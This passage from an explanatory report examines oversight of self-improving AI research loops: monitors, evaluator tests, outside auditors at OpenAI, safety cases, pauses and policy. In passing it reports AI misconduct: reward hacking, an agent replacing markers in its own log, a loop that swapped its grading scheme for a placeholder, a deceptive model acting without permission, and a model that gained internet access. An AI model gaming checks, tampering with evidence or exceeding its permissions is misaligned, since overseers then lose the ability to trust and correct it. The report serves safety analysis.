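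OpenAI also uses automated monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. If an alert suggests a serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The pause rule is a sensible way to handle limited review capacity, because work stops when people can't reach a judgment in time, but it provides no protection if the monitors miss the problem.

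### Limits that happen to exist and limits that people impose

The limits on evaluation, memory and diversity exist because good loops are hard to build. Nobody designed them as safeguards, so a developer can overcome them without anyone's permission. Reward hacking can also slow progress, but it does so by corrupting the evidence people need to oversee the loop. Safeguards that people impose can stay in place even after a loop can make progress without people, but only while someone enforces them.

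Reference tests catch an evaluator that has become too lenient, provided the loop cannot change the tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses fixed labelled cases for this when it replaces its evaluators. Such tests miss faults they do not cover, such as the skipped certificate check. They can also fail if the agent controls the evidence, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent replaced the markers in its log. They become less relevant as the system takes on new kinds of work.

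People cannot approve every change in a fast loop, but they could approve changes to the evaluator, which are much rarer. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaced its code reviewer only 11 times in its software engineering run. A person reading the changes would probably have stopped Wahi's loop from replacing its marking scheme with a placeholder. But approving evaluator changes would not have helped in Zhou's experiment, because training changed the answers, not the judge's instructions. An approver may also miss a harmful change in wording unless someone tests the new evaluator on cases with known answers.

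The National Law Review article proposes a broader rule that would require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A named senior person would be responsible for the system and have the authority to pause it, just as financial firms name supervisors for their trading algorithms. This would make it clear who is responsible, but the supervisor would still need enough time and understanding to use that authority well.

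Readable records of memory would let a reviewer find an instruction such as "skip the certificate check" and see which later agents inherited it. Pu and colleagues argue that reviewers need to know what changed and why the system accepted it, and to be able to reverse it. Records are less useful when a lesson is plausible but wrong, when thousands of lessons accumulate, or when training has already built a lesson into the model's weights. Deleting an instruction also does not repair code that agents wrote while following it.

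OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks records of a model's reasoning are also becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of development.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

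Outside auditors can catch errors that a developer's staff overlook or have reasons to ignore. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

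| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
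| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's assessment comes closest to addressing the problem of shared evaluations, because it examines the tests themselves. If those tests miss a type of misconduct, a faulty model may pass both OpenAI's checks and the loop's. Apollo has stronger publication rights than the table suggests. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

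Mowshowitz argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and it limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the July incident and know how such collaborations work.

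ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between leading AI companies and the US government.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can find faults that remain after a company has tightened its controls. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. But auditors can examine only what their agreement with the company covers, and they may share the biases of the tests or AI tools they use.

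### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes applying it before a model is finished, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The timing matters because a model in training or testing can cause harm long before anyone decides whether to release it, as happened in July.

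OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how the company runs a training project, and investigations after something goes wrong. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run. Staff would also record dissenting views and consider in advance how the run might fail.

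A safety case could catch a weak assumption that no single test would reveal. For example, a developer might rely on one monitor to detect cheating and a second as a backup. If both make the same mistakes, a good safety case would show that the backup adds no protection. But a careful safety case based on a misleading evaluation could make people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Mowshowitz worries that such a document may miss risks that nobody thought to list. He would also treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Otherwise, a company could learn too little from failures that happened to cause no harm. He considers the guidelines much better than current practice but doubts they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

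The people writing a safety case also need time to do it well. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that its pace leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thinks new rules will not be enough unless AI companies also use redundant protections against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do.

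According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had by 18 November introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company says these requirements slow its releases. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but the company still produces the evidence and makes the initial judgment.

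### Pauses and calls to slow development

A pause gives people time to investigate and stops a known fault from spreading through further training, but it does not detect faults by itself. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model briefly gained limited internet access in September. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional safeguards and without live internet access. The pause led to a lasting change, but METR and Redwood's later findings show that it did not resolve every weakness.

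OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. The company's tests prevented the model's deployment but did not end development of that line of models. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training.

In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki argued that development should move only as fast as confidence in safety allows. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes for more voluntary slowdowns until companies have shared safety standards. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki's position is that OpenAI would hold back further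 scaling on its own if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their progress. In an earlier essay, he proposed compulsory testing by outside organizations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that these tests would cover automated AI research as well as cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. A government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

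These calls come from people whose companies are still trying to automate research. Their concerns can be sincere, but their position shows why a voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain. Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company leads. It expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an agreement would need to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be difficult to verify because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

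### Rules beyond a single company

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responded with 23 policy recommendations. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, their aims include letting governments shift computing power and skilled people from making models more capable to applying existing ones, and speeding up work that makes automated research safer or society more resilient. Both would give oversight time to catch up without stopping all AI work.

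RAND's paper, published in October, recommends policy options meant to work well whether self-improvement is fast or slow. Sarma and colleagues note that developers do not systematically report how much research they have automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Without these figures, a government could not tell whether a new model reflects a stronger loop or just a larger budget.

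Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security problem, because these agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Reporting would show how much authority such agents have, but not that a particular agent was secure.

By December 2026, companies had adopted more of these ideas than governments had made compulsory. OpenAI had introduced safety cases, broader monitoring and limited outside assessments, and its *Safety* page listed Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The company had also called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

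Any rule that requires a pause needs a trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has begun a project on controls for recursive self-improvement, points out that there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. A capability audit, combined with evidence about how much work people can still review and how quickly they detect faults, would be a better trigger than a development score.
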